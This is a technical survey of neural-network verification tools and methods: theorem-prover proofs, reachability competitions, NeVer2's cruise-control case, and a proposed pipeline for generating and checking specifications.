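Certificates let users check one result at a time, after the verifier has finished. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) instead prove part of a verifier correct before it runs. Their tool, VeRAPAk, cuts the set of inputs into boxes and passes each box to an outside verifier. If the part that does the cutting skipped a box, VeRAPAk could report a proof that doesn't cover every input.

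They modelled this part in Dafny and proved that the boxes fill the original region without overlapping. For example, cutting a 10 by 8 rectangle into four along each side gives 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2. The model's logic takes about 100 lines, or about 400 with the statements and hints that Dafny needs for the proof. Dafny checks everything in 2 minutes and 8 seconds.

Davis and colleagues also proved that the cutting always stops, even if the outside verifier answers "unknown" every time. Exact numbers can be halved forever, so each box in the model carries a counter of the cuts it has left. The counter's starting value comes from the smallest gap between two 32-bit numbers, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. For an image of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, it allows 149 halvings per pixel, or 116,816 in a row. The guarantee is weak in practice because the number of boxes can double with each halving, and a run could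 take longer than anyone can wait.

The proof assumes the outside verifier's results are correct, and it covers the Dafny model rather than VeRAPAk's Python code. To connect the two, Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 randomly altered boxes. They found no violation of the proved properties, but they allowed for rounding errors of about one part in 10,000, so the test could miss a very thin gap between boxes.

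The published algorithm goes wrong at the limits of 32-bit precision. If the two ends of a range are neighbouring floating-point numbers, the midpoint rounds to one of them. Depending on which, either one of the "halves" is the whole range again, or both contain only the lower end and the upper end is lost. Boxes will rarely get that small, but the proof rules out these failures only for exact numbers.

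### From the network to the car

A proof that the car stops in time also has to cover the car's physics, and people can build one in an interactive theorem prover. Vehicle's 2022 version, by Daggitt and colleagues, could export verified properties only to Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). Export to each of the four provers took fewer than 1,000 lines in Vehicle's compiler, while connecting Vehicle to training software and verifiers took about 64,000.

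The export leaves out the network's weights. In Agda, Rocq and Imandra, the network appears only as a function name and a type, and the verified property appears as an axiom, which the prover accepts without proof. Isabelle treats the property as an assumption of the theorems that use it. The 2022 proof in Agda used a network with more than 20,000 neurons, while earlier attempts to write out a whole network inside a prover reached only 10 or 20.

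In Agda and Rocq, each check of the proof also calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored verification result and compares a fingerprint of the network file. The check can therefore detect whether someone has retrained the network since it was verified. The versions for Isabelle and Imandra don't have this safeguard yet.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in each of the four provers that the car in the cross-wind never leaves the road. In their model, the road extends 3 m to either side of its centre. In each time step, the wind can shift the car's sideways movement by at most 1 m, and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 m.

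The main step takes only a little algebra. Let q be the car's previous position and p its current one. If nothing changed, the car would repeat its last sideways movement and end up at 2p − q. A change in the wind, w, and the network's correction, y, take it to

next position = 2p − q + y + w.

The network receives the sensor readings p + e and q + d, where e and d are the errors. The property that Marabou verified keeps y within 1.25 of (q + d) − 2(p + e). Substituting this makes both positions cancel:

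next position = d − 2e + w + r,

where r is the network's remaining freedom and is smaller than 1.25 in size. The right-hand side is therefore smaller than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.25 = 3, and the car is still on the road. Its next sensor reading is within 3.25 m of the centre, as the network's precondition requires, so the argument applies again at the next step and at every later one.

The sum uses up the entire 3 m. If rounding in the car's computer pushed y a millionth of a metre past its limit, the theorem would no longer apply. The practical harm would be negligible here, but the example shows how a rounding error in the network can invalidate a proof about the whole system.

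### A device that doses an antibiotic

The crosswind car moves in discrete steps. For a system that changes continuously, Daggitt and colleagues chose a device that administers vancomycin, an antibiotic. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In their model, a dose D leads after time t to a concentration of

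C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

V is the patient's blood volume, and kₐ and kₑ measure how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

The network must keep the current concentration plus the new dose's peak from exceeding a safe limit. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. Marabou verified this requirement for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

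The proof in Rocq, about 1,200 lines long, extends this to any number of doses. It assumes that the device waits at least as long between doses as a dose takes to peak. The level of drug already in the blood is then falling whenever a new dose arrives, so the total can't exceed the sum that Marabou checked. The concentration therefore stays between zero and the safe limit at every moment, however long the treatment lasts. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first such proof for a continuous system in a general-purpose prover.

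The theorem rules out overdoses, but a network that never gives any drug would satisfy it too. Daggitt and colleagues trained their network on the specification to show that a network could satisfy it, so the case study doesn't test whether the device would treat anyone. The model also treats the patient as a single volume of blood with known, constant rates.

Rocq checks every step except the axiom about the network, for which users have to trust Vehicle and Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues suggest that proof certificates could fill this gap in future by letting Rocq check Marabou's proofs instead of trusting its results.

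### Following a controller through time

For both the car and the dosing device, a person had to work out which property of the network would make the whole system safe. Reachability analysis avoids this step by computing every state the system could reach. It begins with the set of all permitted starting states and bounds the network's outputs over that set, as a verifier would. It then computes every state the physics could lead to before the network runs again, and repeats the process from this new set. If none of the sets overlaps an unsafe region, the system is safe up to the time when the analysis ends.

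Each set is usually a little too large, and the excess can grow quickly. For example, suppose a cart's position x starts between −1 and 1, and at each step a controller applies a correction of −x/2. The cart halves its distance from the centre each time, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of the centre. A tool that treats the position and the correction as independent adds the ranges [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5] after one step. After ten steps, its range is about [−58, 58]. Better tools therefore track how the correction depends on the position.

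ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares tools for this kind of analysis. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural networks as controllers. The competition doesn't rank the tools, but its result tables allow a count of how many benchmarks each of them settled, by a proof or a violation:

| Tool | Settled in full | Settled in part |
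|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | 10 | 0 |
| CORA | 9 | 2 |
| JuliaReach | 7 | 4 |

"In part" means the tool settled only some of the benchmark's cases or had to use a smaller set of starting states. The fourth tool, immrax, reported results on five benchmarks. However, it assumes a controller that reacts continuously, while the benchmarks run the network at fixed intervals.

All four tools verified the cruise-control benchmark, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. In it, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the network, which runs every tenth of a second, has to keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The 12-variable model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, took much longer. CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour.

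Violations are also harder to confirm than for a network alone, because a simulation only approximates the physics. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute bounds guaranteed to contain each violating run. CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach all found that the aeroplane in one benchmark leaves its permitted range within two seconds.

### Where the closed-loop tools struggle

One benchmark models a system related to ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The specification requires the aircraft to avoid a near-collision whatever acceleration the pilot chooses from a short list. The tools couldn't handle every combination of choices efficiently, so they checked only two strategies, in which the pilot always picks the middle option or always picks the worst one. With an initial descent of 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second, both strategies led to a violation, which also disproves the full specification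 because one bad sequence of choices is enough to break it. At 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both strategies safe, but this doesn't prove the full specification because a pilot could mix the options.

No tool settled the benchmark in which one spacecraft docks with another. The speed limit depends on the distance between the spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. The starting states also leave little room for error, because the fastest permitted start is about 0.396 m/s and the limit at the closest starting position is about 0.403 m/s. A computed set of states that is even 2% too large therefore includes violations. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting speeds in each direction.

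CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, was almost as hard. The network runs every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the excess can grow over 500 steps. Only CORA completed a proof, after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its size.

Training a controller on whole sets of inputs instead of single points can make it much easier to verify. The competition supplied two networks for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, one with standard training and one trained on sets. CORA verified the standard network in 412 seconds and the other in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the network trained on sets.

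The four tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became faster. The controllers they checked have at most about a thousand neurons and receive the system's state directly, without a camera. The proofs cover only the time up to a set limit, which is 40 seconds at most. Daggitt and colleagues note that such tools rarely get past a few hundred steps, whereas the algebra for the crosswind car covers every future step. The advantage of reachability analysis is that people don't have to find that algebra.

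A proof about a network can fail to hold when the network runs on a different schedule, as a pendulum benchmark shows. The network has to keep the pendulum within a given range of angles from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it succeeds when it runs every 0.05 seconds. For a controller that reacts continuously, immrax found a starting position from which the pendulum reaches the range too late. The network and the physics are the same in both cases, so anyone who relies on the proof has to check that the real software runs the network on the schedule used in the proof.

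## Why does no single tool cover the whole workflow?

Each tool described so far automates one part of the path from a requirement to a checked network. The table below compares five of them with NeVer2, an open-source program for designing, training and verifying networks. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) present it in *NeVer2* as the only program of its kind. "Tool" means that a program does the step, "user" that a person does it, and "shared" that the program does part of it. A dash means the tool has no such step.

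| Step | NeVer2 | CAISAR | Vehicle | NNV3 | AutoSpec with auto_LiRPA | Elboher and colleagues' prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the network | tool | – | shared | – | – | – |
| State the requirement | user | user | user | user | – | user |
| Write the specification | user | user | user | user | tool | shared |
| Translate it into a query | shared | tool | tool | shared | tool | tool |
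| Export the network | tool | shared | user | user | user | user |
| Run the verifier | tool | tool | tool | tool | tool | tool |
| Judge the answer | user | shared | shared | shared | user | user |
| Repair | user | user | shared | user | user | user |
| Check again after a change | user | user | shared | user | user | user |
| Main thing missing | a source of properties | training | verifiers other than Marabou | a source of properties | a standard of correctness besides the data | numerical conditions, such as an age limit |

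All six tools run a verifier, but only two write specifications automatically, and neither of those trains or repairs a network. Vehicle counts as covering repair because it can turn a specification into a training objective, and as covering rechecking because its exports to Agda and Rocq detect when the network has changed.

### NeVer2, from an empty canvas to a verdict

NeVer2 is for engineers who know their own field but have little or no experience of verification. They build a network by placing blocks for its layers on a canvas, and if two layers don't fit together, the program displays an explanation. They then choose a dataset and training settings in dialog boxes, and the program trains the network with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

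To add a property, the user attaches one block to the network's input and another to its output. The conditions can be raw logical constraints, a lower and upper bound for each input, or linear constraints entered one variable at a time. The verification software behind the interface also has a template for local robustness. The user then picks one of three verification methods, all based on star sets, and clicks a button.

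The complete method is exact, the over-approximate method never splits a star, and the mixed method splits only at the neurons that would cause the largest errors.

NeVer2's design could mislead its intended users in two ways. It reports only "True" or "False", but with the two faster methods "False" can also mean that the bounds were too loose, in which case the result should be "unknown". It also leaves the embedding gap to users, who have to scale every limit by hand.

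NeVer2's canvas also offers 17 kinds of layer, including convolution and pooling, but its verifier can handle only fully connected layers with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. A user can therefore design and train a network in NeVer2 that the tool can't verify.

### The cruise control case

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2022), Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues tried the tool on an adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed but keeps a safe distance from the car in front. They trained networks to imitate a conventional controller like those in production cars. They had no car simulator, so they drew a million random inputs for each of 16 settings and recorded the controller's output.

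Each network receives the car's own speed vₚ, the speed vᵣ of the car in front relative to it, and the distance D between them. It returns an acceleration a. The three networks have 30, 90 and 70 hidden neurons. In the published results, the driver keeps a time gap of 1.5 seconds plus a margin of 5 m, and the three properties are:

- OutBounds: for all permitted inputs, −3 ≤ a ≤ 1.
- Near0: if 1.5vᵣ + 5 ≥ D + ε, then −3 ≤ a ≤ 0, so the car doesn't speed up when it is too close.
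- Far0: if 1.5vᵣ + 5 ≤ D − ε, then 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, so the car doesn't slow down when it has plenty of room.

The tolerance ε is either 0 or 20 m, which gives five properties for each network and 15 cases in all. The complete method settled each case in under a minute and proved five: OutBounds on all three networks and, with ε = 20 m, Far0 on the smallest network and Near0 on the one with 70 neurons. The faster methods had returned "False" for that Near0 case.

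The properties contain a mistake. Demarchi and colleagues define the safe distance as the time gap multiplied by the car's own speed, vₚ, but the formulas use the relative speed, vᵣ. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, 30 m apart. The safe distance is 1.5 × 30 + 5 = 50 m, so the car is much too close. But vᵣ is 0, so the formulas give a safe distance of 5 m. Near0 therefore doesn't apply, and Far0 forbids the car to brake, for either value of ε.

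The problem is worse when the gap is closing, because vᵣ is then negative by definition. At −10 m/s, the formulas give a safe distance of −10 m, so with ε = 0, Far0 forbids braking at any distance, even 1 m. If NeVer2 received the formulas as printed, a network that had learned to drive well should fail Far0. All three networks failed it with ε = 0.

A network that always returns 0 would satisfy all the properties, although it would never brake. NeVer2 doesn't reveal this problem, since it correctly checks whatever properties the user enters.

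The later paper by Demarchi and colleagues uses the same case study, again with three networks and five properties, but reports violations in all 15 cases. Either the networks or the properties changed between the two papers, or one set of results is wrong.

### Has a newer tool filled the gaps?

The tools released in 2026 mostly handle verification, a step that already had many tools. NNV3 verifies more kinds of networks and properties, but its listed features don't include generating specifications. Two new tools, n2v and Vibecheck, are also verifiers.

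Two of the competition's entrants do a little more. CORA also trains networks to be robust. In a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, ACT's developers write that its front end supports "model and specification synthesis and translation". The description covers only converting models and specifications into ACT's internal format, and doesn't explain how ACT would perform the missing step of deriving a property from a requirement. ACT also compares sampled runs with its own bounds to catch errors in the verifier, which helps a user judge the answer.

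The prototype by Elboher and colleagues is the main 2026 addition to the row for writing specifications, but a person must still approve each region.

### Five features that no tool combined

In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight tools on five features they wanted in a verification tool and found that none had all five.

| Feature | Tools credited in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
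| Exact definition of what a specification means | Vehicle, CAISAR, CBMC, ESBMC | VNN-LIB 2.0 defines queries, but ONNX still has no formal semantics |
| Handles the embedding gap | Vehicle | CAISAR too, at least for scaling |
| Handles the implementation gap | CAISAR, Marabou, QEBVerif, Aster, CBMC, ESBMC | no further tool among the eight |
| Proof certificates | Marabou, and CBMC in a general form | NeuralSAT's team has published a method |
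| Training towards the specification | Vehicle | CORA too, for robustness |

QEBVerif and Aster are for networks that calculate with low-precision numbers. No tool had more than three of the features, and α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, had none. CAISAR now also covers the embedding gap, which gives it three features, the same as Vehicle. Crediting it with covering the implementation gap seems generous, though, because Alberti and colleagues note that CAISAR writes its specifications in 64-bit arithmetic, while the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit.

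NeVer2 wasn't among the eight tools compared. It joins the most steps, but it would probably have scored zero because the five features concern how trustworthy each step is. It does train networks, but on data rather than to meet a specification. None of the features concerns where a specification comes from, so even with a tool that had all five, somebody would still need to write the specification.

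### Why nobody has joined the steps

The table shows that no tool connects all the steps and that hardly any tool writes the specification. The usual explanations account for one of these gaps, but seldom both.

**Most tasks have no written definition of correct behaviour.** Alberti and colleagues consider it often impractical, if not impossible, to specify what a network should do with images or text. Even the set of inputs that matter is hard to define. A specification for a network that recognises birds should cover realistic photographs and exclude random noise, but no formula separates the two. Cordeiro and colleagues report that people usually use small regions around the training images instead.

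This explains the missing specifications for images well, but it is a weaker explanation for controllers. Demarchi and colleagues had a controller that gave a trusted answer for every input, and the designers of ACAS Xu had a complete lookup table, yet in both cases people wrote the properties by hand.

**Tools accept different formats.** When Demarchi and colleagues tried to run the cruise control properties on other verifiers, neither α,β-CROWN nor NNV could represent them. The preconditions of Near0 and Far0 compare two inputs, so they can't be written as a box, which gives each input its own fixed range. NNV's algorithm could probably have handled them, but its property parser could not.

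A similar limit in the first version of VNN-LIB affected LinearizeNN, a competition benchmark in which the allowed output depends on the input. LinearizeNN works around this by adding a connection to the network that copies the inputs to the output.

This obstacle is shrinking. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 were available in VNN-LIB 2.0, the language that Roy and colleagues designed, and four of the extended benchmarks existed only in that version. α,β-CROWN scored highest on all four. The organisers want to move fully to version 2.0 next year and adopt its standard command line. Better formats make tools easier to connect, but they don't produce the specifications.

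**Competitions favour local robustness.** Going by the benchmark descriptions, 12 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 required only some form of local robustness. They contain about 70% of the instances, although nearly half of those come from safeNLP. Each benchmark has equal weight in the score, so robustness accounts for about half of it. The four benchmarks that need VNN-LIB 2.0 went into the extended track because fewer than half of the participants voted for them.

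The competition may steer developers towards robustness, but it also reflects what people can specify. A benchmark designer needs dozens of instances. SafeNLP has 1,054 different specifications, which a program generated from sentences. ACAS Xu has ten, and reaches 186 instances because the designers check four of them on all 45 networks. More importantly, every instance in the competition comes with its property already written, so a tool would earn no points for generating good properties.

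**Proofs take a lot of computation.** In the comparison by Demarchi and colleagues, which allowed 15 minutes per problem, NeVer2's complete method solved 332 of the 499 problems, NNV solved 271, and α,β-CROWN solved 482. On one benchmark, Dubins Rejoin, NeVer2 solved 6 of 96 problems and α,β-CROWN solved all 96. NeVer2's own verifier caused the difficulty there, and a team that builds every step itself will struggle to keep each one up to date.

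Computing time is a bigger obstacle to repeating the whole process. If a program proposes 1,000 specifications and the verifier needs 100 seconds for each, one round takes almost 28 hours on one machine, and the developer has to repeat it after every retraining. But computing time can't be the reason people write the properties for ACAS Xu, which is no longer hard to verify.

**Different research groups work on different steps.** Machine-learning researchers developed ways to train networks towards a property, and verification researchers developed ways to prove one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe these as parallel pipelines and note that the property used in training can differ from the one proved, even for robustness.

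Even tools developed within one group can be fragmented. According to Tumlin and colleagues, several features of NNV3 were previously independent prototypes, each with its own interface and way of running experiments. This fragmentation leaves users to choose among the verifiers and configure them.

But a team of four built NeVer2, so a small group can connect the steps if it accepts a weaker verifier. Coding agents like the one behind Vibecheck should make this easier. If lack of labour were the main cause, we would expect tools that cover the whole workflow to appear soon, but they would still lack a definition of correct behaviour.

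### Why robustness is the exception

The formula for local robustness works for every labelled example in a dataset, so one formula can produce many specifications. The traffic-sign benchmark uses three networks, three images per network and five values of ε, which gives 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 specifications. Using 1,000 images per network would have given 15,000 specifications without requiring any more thought.

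The label gives the right answer at one point, and the formula assumes that the answer stays the same nearby. For the braking controller, a record with a gap of 18 m and a brake command of 0.7 could produce the formula "for gaps between 17.5 and 18.5 m, brake between 0.6 and 0.8". The program could not derive the engineer's rule that 0.5 is enough from such records, however many it used.

The assumption also fails where nearby inputs have different correct answers. Some researchers therefore use a weaker property that lets the network change its decision near a decision boundary, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this property is harder to specify and verify.

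Other formulas can be reused in a similar way if a person adds one fact. For fairness, that fact is which attribute is sensitive. NNV3 can then check any number of applicants and report the share for whom it has proved that the decision is fair. For monotonicity, the fact is which way the output should move. One such fact can produce thousands of specifications, so there is room to automate more of these properties, which fall between robustness and the properties that people write one at a time.

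### Can a program choose what to prove?

One objection is that the missing step can't be automated at all, because choosing a specification means deciding what people want, and a program that did this by itself would be setting safety policy. The cruise control case supports this, because raising ε from 0 to 20 m changed two verdicts from "violated" to "holds", and nothing in the networks or the data determines which tolerance is right. The engineers behind ACAS Xu likewise had to decide that a violation of property 2 was acceptable.

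A program can propose candidate specifications, check them and rank them, then leave the decision to a person. For the cruise control, it could have proposed one version of Far0 with the car's own speed and one with the relative speed, then searched for a case where they differ. The engineer would have seen two cars at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and would only have had to say whether braking should be allowed. The program could also have run the original controller on that case. If the controller brakes, the printed version of Far0 contradicts the behaviour the network is supposed to copy.

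Simple checks could also have shown that a constant output of 0 satisfies every property in the set. The engineer might then have added a property that requires braking in an emergency. These checks require no judgement about what is safe, and they would have improved the specification before anyone ran a verifier.

How much work this saves depends on the quality of the candidates. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o translated plain language into a formal planning language. Of the translations, 96.1% were well formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. Newer models probably do better, but a reviewer who approved every well-formed translation in this test would have let most of the errors through.

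Ranking the candidate specifications still requires some judgement. If the program ranks them by how many records satisfy them, it favours common situations, and a rule for emergencies may end up far down the list because the data contain few emergencies. The program may also fail to propose a specification at all, so engineers would still have to work out what is missing from the list, which is harder than judging the items on it.

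## What would a tool that generates and verifies specifications need?

Separate programs can already propose specifications, translate them, search for counterexamples and prove properties. A tool that combined these steps would also have to catch bad specifications before they reach the verifier and work out what each failure means. For neural networks, people still do nearly all of that work by hand. The table shows one possible design, and its last column marks which parts exist and which are only proposed.

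| Step | Input | Output | Failure signal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather requirements and data | documents, records, any older controller, the car's scaling code | requirements with units and sources, plus a set of records | a requirement about something the network neither receives nor returns | proposal for networks |
| 2. Propose specifications | requirements and records | candidates, each linked to its source | a requirement with no candidate | exists in separate tools |
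| 3. Reject vacuous or contradictory ones | candidates | a smaller set, with a reason for each rejection | an empty precondition, or two candidates that no output can satisfy | exists for other software |
| 4. Get approval | candidates in plain language, with examples | approved specifications | the reviewer refuses | exists for image regions |
| 5. Compile | approved specifications and the scaling | queries | a compiler error | exists |
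| 6. Search for quick counterexamples | queries and network | counterexamples, and the queries still open | a counterexample | exists |
| 7. Prove | open queries | "holds", "violated" or "unknown" | "violated" or "unknown" | exists |
| 8. Check the certificate | the verifier's record of its proof | a confirmed proof | the checker rejects the record | exists for Marabou |
| 9. Sort the failures | counterexample, the car's program, records | a cause: network, specification or translation | the evidence fits no single cause | proposal |
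| 10. Repair | the failure and its cause | a new network, specification or translation | the failure returns, or a new one appears | training exists, the rest is a proposal |
| 11. Recheck after changes | stored results and changed files | a list of lapsed results, then new verdicts | a file no longer matches its stored fingerprint | partly exists |

The order puts fast checks before slow ones. A solver can find an empty precondition in a fraction of a second, while a verifier may spend minutes on a specification not worth checking. Approval comes before compilation because an engineer can judge "20 m" more easily than "0.2". It also has to come before the proof, since a specification that is too lenient can pass every later step.

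### Rejecting bad specifications early

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, describe VERIMED, a tool that translates requirements for medical devices into logic and runs four solver checks on them. Here they are, applied to the braking controller:

| Check | What the solver looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | a case that meets the precondition | "scaled speed at least 10", which no input meets |
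| Violability | a case that breaks the requirement | "brake at least 0", which no command can break |
| Consistency | a case that satisfies all the requirements together | "brake at least 0.5" and "brake at most 0.3", both for every input |
| Redundancy | a case that breaks one requirement but satisfies the rest | "brake at least 0.4", which follows from "at least 0.5" |

The consistency check is too weak for a neural network because it only requires that the rules can be satisfied together at one input, even though the network has to respond to every input. Suppose a generator proposes the usual braking rule and adds a comfort rule that limits the brake command to 0.3 when the closing speed is at most 12 m/s. The pair passes because the solver can satisfy both rules at a gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s, where neither applies. But at a gap of 18 m and a closing speed of 11 m/s,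 no brake command satisfies both.

The tool should therefore compare specifications in pairs. If two preconditions overlap, their permitted outputs must overlap too. When the network has one output and each specification permits one range, checking pairs is enough, because ranges that all overlap one another share a common point. A program can compare all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 box-shaped preconditions in seconds. If it counts boxes that touch as overlapping, it will also catch specifications that require a sudden jump in the output, which no ReLU network can make.

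Without such a check, contradictions are easy to miss. Jin and colleagues count a record that falls in several boxes as correct only if it satisfies all of them, so a contradiction between two boxes lowers the score without being identified as the cause.

Hall and Eiers treat redundancy in a specification as a reason for review, and a tool for networks should also leave the decision to a person. Among 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, they found two that were redundant and none that were vacuous. One of the redundant requirements is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein line falls below a limit. Another requirement states that this pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so the solver found that the alarm's condition could never arise. A tool that automatically deleted redundant requirements would have removed this safety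 alarm from the specification.

Translating a specification back into plain language doesn't replace these checks. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into formal statements, describes a theorem whose assumptions contradicted one another even though its translation back into words had passed as faithful. The case led to a new test in which a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion. The equivalent test for a network is to rerun the query without its output line.

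### Getting approval

VERIMED also looks for ambiguous requirements before anyone approves them. A language model formalises each requirement five times, and a solver checks whether the versions are equivalent. For 12 of the 64 requirements, they were not. For instance, two of the requirements set thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. The model then rewrote the text until all five versions agreed. Agreement between versions from the same model is weak evidence that the meaning is right, so the user still has to review the result.

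A reviewer needs examples as well as a sentence stating the rule. For the braking rule, a solver could supply cases at the rule's limits. At 20 m and 10 m/s, a command of 0.49 fails, while at 20.1 m any command passes. An engineer who meant the rule to start at 25 m would probably notice the error.

A tool should allow an approved specification to be reopened when later evidence suggests it is wrong, because approval won't catch every error. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of computer-generated programs and proofs in Lean, examined 161 reference specifications that were supposed to be correct and flagged 80 of them at least once as having bugs, though some of the flags may be mistaken.

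Reviewing is also slow. At two minutes each, 1,000 specifications would take one person 33 hours. More computers would speed up verification but not review, so the tool should merge similar candidates before showing them to a reviewer.

### Working through one failure

Suppose the tool finds a counterexample at a gap of 18 m and a closing speed of 12 m/s. The network returns a brake command of 0.4, but the specification requires at least 0.5. The verifier returns the scaled input (0.18, 0.30), so the tool first converts it back into metres and metres per second, as Vehicle does.

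Next, the tool replays the case in the program that runs in the car. It supplies 18 m and 12 m/s, then records the numbers that reach the network and the command that comes out. If the network receives (0.15, 0.30) and the program returns 0.6, the car's software must be dividing gaps by 120, while the specification divides them by 100. In the car, a scaled gap of 0.18 stands for 21.6 m, which the requirement doesn't cover. The translation is wrong, and retraining the network wouldn't fix it.

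If the network received (0.18, 0.30) and still returned 0.6, the scaling is correct. The car must then be running a different network file, or the exported file must compute something different from the original.

Now suppose the program returns 0.4 as well. The translation is correct at this point, so the fault lies in the network or the specification. The tool looks up recorded moments of good driving with gaps of 17 to 19 m and closing speeds of 11 to 13 m/s:

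- If the drivers braked at 0.55 to 0.8, the network is probably wrong.
- If they braked at 0.35 to 0.45 and always stopped in time, the specification may be too strict.
- If there are no such records, the network had no examples to learn from here, and the data can't settle the matter.

Some simple physics may settle it instead. Assume that full braking slows the car by 8 m/s², that weaker commands slow it in proportion, and that the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. At a closing speed v and a deceleration a, the gap shrinks by v²/(2a) before the car stops closing in:

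command 0.4: 12²/(2 × 3.2) = 22.5 m

command 0.5: 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 m

If the command stayed at 0.4, the car would hit the vehicle ahead. At 0.5, it would only just avoid a collision, so the network is wrong and the specification is barely strict enough.

The same formula also shows that the specification is too weak, which no counterexample could have revealed. At 18 m and 16 m/s, the car must decelerate at 16²/(2 × 18) = 7.1 m/s², which requires a command of about 0.89. The specification accepts 0.5, so a network could pass verification and still cause a crash. The engineer should therefore strengthen the specification as well as repair the network.

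The tool would also need to work out why a verifier returns "unknown." *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that when verification of an ordinary program fails, it is often unclear whether the specification is wrong or the prover is too weak. The study therefore first tested its verifiers on specifications written by people. A tool for neural networks could similarly test its verifier on a few simple properties. If the verifier times out on those as well, the likely cause is the network's size or design, which rewriting the specification won't fix.

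### Repair by training on the specification

When the specification is at fault, a language model can propose a correction, and seeing a concrete counterexample helps it do so. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given state and used a solver to check the answers. The model could revise each rejected answer up to five times. The solver eventually accepted 55.4% of the answers when the model got no feedback, 80.0% when it saw which requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when it also saw a concrete counterexample.

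A model could also turn a failure into a pass by weakening the requirement, say from 0.5 to 0.4, so every changed specification needs new approval.

When the network is at fault, the tool can retrain it on the specification itself. Vehicle turns a specification into a loss function, which is zero where the network complies and grows with the size of the violation. With DL2, one of the five methods that Vehicle offers, the loss for the braking rule at an input x would be

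loss(x) = max(0, 0.5 − f(x)).

At (0.18, 0.30), where f(x) is 0.4, the loss is 0.1. Vehicle separates the conditions on the inputs (the precondition) from those on the output, so training can sample only inputs that meet the precondition. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at those samples. Training normally needs the recorded data too, because a network that always brakes fully has zero loss on this rule.

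Daggitt and colleagues say that this kind of training works well in practice but does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification, and that getting such a guarantee is an open problem. Training measures the loss only at the sampled inputs, so the loss can be zero at all of them while the network returns 0.45 at an input between them. Retraining also invalidates every earlier proof, so the verifier has to run again on all the specifications, including those that passed.

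In Vehicle, training and verification target the same property. Daggitt and colleagues proved that its training loss function and verifier queries are logically equivalent in a general sense.

### The cost of 1,000 specifications

If the verifier needs 3.6 minutes for each of 1,000 generated specifications, checking them all takes 60 hours on one machine, and repeating this for five rounds of retraining takes 12.5 days. A 12-hour overnight run checks only 200 of them, so the tool has to choose which ones to check first.

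To rank specifications, the tool first needs a person to say which violations would do the most harm. Within each level of harm, it can rank them by the results of the quick search. Suppose the lowest brake command that the search found was 0.51 for one specification and 0.9 for another. The specification at 0.51 is more likely to fail, so a developer looking for faults would check it first. That check may also take longer because, according to Vehicle's manual, a verifier slows down as the network gets closer to the limit.

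If one specification covers gaps from 0 to 10 m, another covers gaps from 10 to 20 m, and both require a brake command of at least 0.5, the tool can merge them into a single query. But the merged query may be harder to solve, because a larger box usually leaves more ReLUs unstable. A counterexample in one half also leaves the other half undecided. BaVerLy, the verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), applies this idea to local robustness by checking groups of similar images together. In tests on sets of 100 images of the same class, it verified most images as part of a group. For small sets, choosing groups by similarity made almost no difference.

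**Sharing part of a proof.** *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a verifier, after proving a query, can take the range of values at a middle layer, enlarge it as far as the proof allows, and store it as a template. If a later query with the same postcondition produces only values inside the template at that layer, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

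### Reusing what a search has ruled out

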